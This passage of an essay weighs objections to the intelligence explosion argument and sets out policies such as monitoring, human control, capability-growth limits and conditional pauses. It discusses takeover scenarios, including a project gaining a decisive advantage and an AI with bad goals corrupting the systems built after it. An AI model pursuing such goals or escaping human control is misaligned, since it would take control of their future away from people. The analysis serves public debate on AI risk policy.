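Thorstad's remaining hurdle is that a distant threat gives people less reason to act now. Today's safety methods might be useless for future systems, just as methods designed for rule-based expert systems might be useless for today's neural networks. Future generations will also know more, have more money to spend on the problem, and, if all goes well, face fewer other urgent problems, such as extreme poverty.

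This objection was stronger when he published it in 2024 than it is now. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and Clark thought it more likely than not that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, they will probably have a lot in common with current ones, and the work can't be left to a later generation. This evidence could still be misleading, since AI that speeds up research may be far from able to overpower humanity, but it makes a delay of several decades much harder to defend.

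The objection also depends on the assumption that without an explosion the danger is far away. The word "explosion" describes how fast AI improves once it can do AI research, not when that begins. An explosion could begin as late as 2090, and people could build dangerous systems by ordinary research as early as 2030 without one.

### Not coming, coming slowly, or coming without a loop

Someone who rejects the intelligence explosion might conclude that superintelligence will never come, will come slowly, or will come without AI improving itself. These conclusions have very different consequences for risk.

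Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument fails completely if superintelligence will never come. Being confident that it won't requires a reason to think AI can't get far beyond human level, however long people work on it. Carlsmith's argument could succeed even without superintelligence, because it only requires systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks.

Most of Thorstad's evidence, such as good ideas getting harder to find, supports the view that superintelligence would come slowly. A slow arrival makes a sudden takeover by one project much less likely, but the slowly developed AI would eventually be just as capable and could have the same bad goals. In the discussion under the forum's *Summary*, one participant argues that growth has to continue for a long time to produce a real break in history. Another replies that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent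 agents and no longer control their own future. On that view, the only difference between AI getting there in a week and in thirty years is that thirty years leaves far more time to prepare.

Proving that recursive self-improvement will not sustain itself would not show that AI will progress slowly, because superintelligence could still arrive quickly without a feedback loop. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's idea of a "hardware overhang", in which plenty of computing power is already available when researchers discover the right software. They could then immediately run a very capable system on a large scale, without any AI having improved another. The project that made the discovery might get the decisive advantage that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear.

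### Small probabilities

Even people who think an explosion is unlikely usually give it some chance. Chalmers writes that if there is "even a small chance" of one, we would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether we can influence the outcome for the better. His reason is that an explosion could end disease and poverty or destroy the human race.

This kind of reasoning is dangerous because it can justify almost anything. If an outcome is valuable enough, multiplying its value by a tiny probability still gives a large number. Fanaticism is philosophers' term for the view that such a gamble is better than a certain, ordinary good, and Hayden Wilkinson has defended it. The Global Priorities Institute's page with the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper also introduces Wilkinson's paper, using an example in which you have £1,500 to give away. One charity distributes mosquito nets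 and would very probably save a life with the money. The other hopes to simulate brains on computers, so that valuable life might continue indefinitely.

One test of the case for acting is whether it holds when we count only the eight billion or so people alive today. Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a safety programme would reduce that risk by a thousandth of its size. The programme would save 80,000 lives on average. Mosquito nets, at £1,500 a life, would save as many for £120 million, so the programme is the better choice if it costs less. If the risk is one in a million, the programme is worth only £12,000, and if it is one in a trillion, about a penny.

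If the risk were one in a trillion, nobody could justify the programme without appealing to vast numbers of future people, and the worry about fanaticism would apply. That worry has no exact boundary, but it clearly doesn't apply to a risk of 1 per cent or more, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. Someone who still assigns a 10 per cent chance to an explosion after refuting the main argument for it is therefore not a fanatic for taking it seriously, provided that an explosion would have a substantial chance of ending badly.

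The calculation also depends on how much good the programme does, and the figure of a thousandth was only an assumption. If nobody can reduce a large risk, there is no reason to spend money trying. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, received over $600 million to fund work on existential risk from AI, and Thorstad thinks that concern on this scale needs an equally strong argument. That is a fair demand for large sums, which could instead go towards poverty or global health, but it is a much weaker objection to Chalmers, who asks only that people think about the question.

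### Policies for an open question

The more a policy costs, the more likely an explosion has to be for the policy to be worthwhile. Suppose an unmanaged explosion would cause $10 billion of avoidable harm (a very low figure, chosen to keep the sums simple). Monitoring that costs $10 million and would prevent the harm is worthwhile if the chance of an explosion is above 0.1 per cent. A pause that costs $2 billion and would also prevent the harm is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20 per cent. Two people who disagree about a pause could therefore still agree about monitoring.

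Most of Ord's reasons for thinking automated AI research could be dangerous apply even if it only speeds up progress by a fixed multiple. It would probably accelerate AI development more than it accelerates safety research or society's ability to respond. A single AI with bad goals could corrupt all the systems that came after it. Each new model could also be so much more capable than the last that nobody would get to learn from the mistakes of systems with intermediate capabilities.

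He lists restrictions that laws, industry standards or a company's own rules could impose:

- careful monitoring;
- keeping meaningful human control;
- a limit on how much capability may rise each month;
- compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability;
- bans on particular approaches to recursive self-improvement.

Monitoring suits an open question best, because it takes little effort and helps answer the question. A company could report how much of its research AI does and whether that is speeding up progress. Meaningful human control slows research more, since people can't check work as fast as AI produces it. But the delay is also a protection, because the work that people still do limits how fast research can go.

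A monthly limit on capability growth needs a reliable measure of capability, which nobody has yet. The limit also has to be lower than it might seem, because growth compounds. A limit of 10 per cent a month would let capability triple in a year and rise about thirtyfold in three years.

A promise to pause under certain conditions should appeal to sceptics, because companies give up very little if the conditions never arise. Companies could agree, for example, to slow down if AI makes their research twice as fast, a threshold that Anthropic already reports on. Agreeing is easier beforehand, when nobody knows who will be in the lead. But people must be able to detect the condition early. A company that waits several months to confirm the acceleration may lose the time that the pause was supposed to provide, while one that reacts to every jump in test scores will sometimes stop for no reason.

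Such agreements also don't help much if only the most careful companies join, since the others could overtake them. This is one reason to involve governments. InfoCom presented Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper in its headline as a call for state control before a possible explosion, and Ord's list includes legislation. A ban is harder to justify than the other measures while the probability of an explosion is uncertain, because it would also delay the medical and scientific advances that Chalmers hopes for.

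If governments slowed AI research and no explosion followed, this would not show that the sceptics were right. Chalmers counts active prevention as a defeater, so his argument predicts an explosion only if nobody prevents it.
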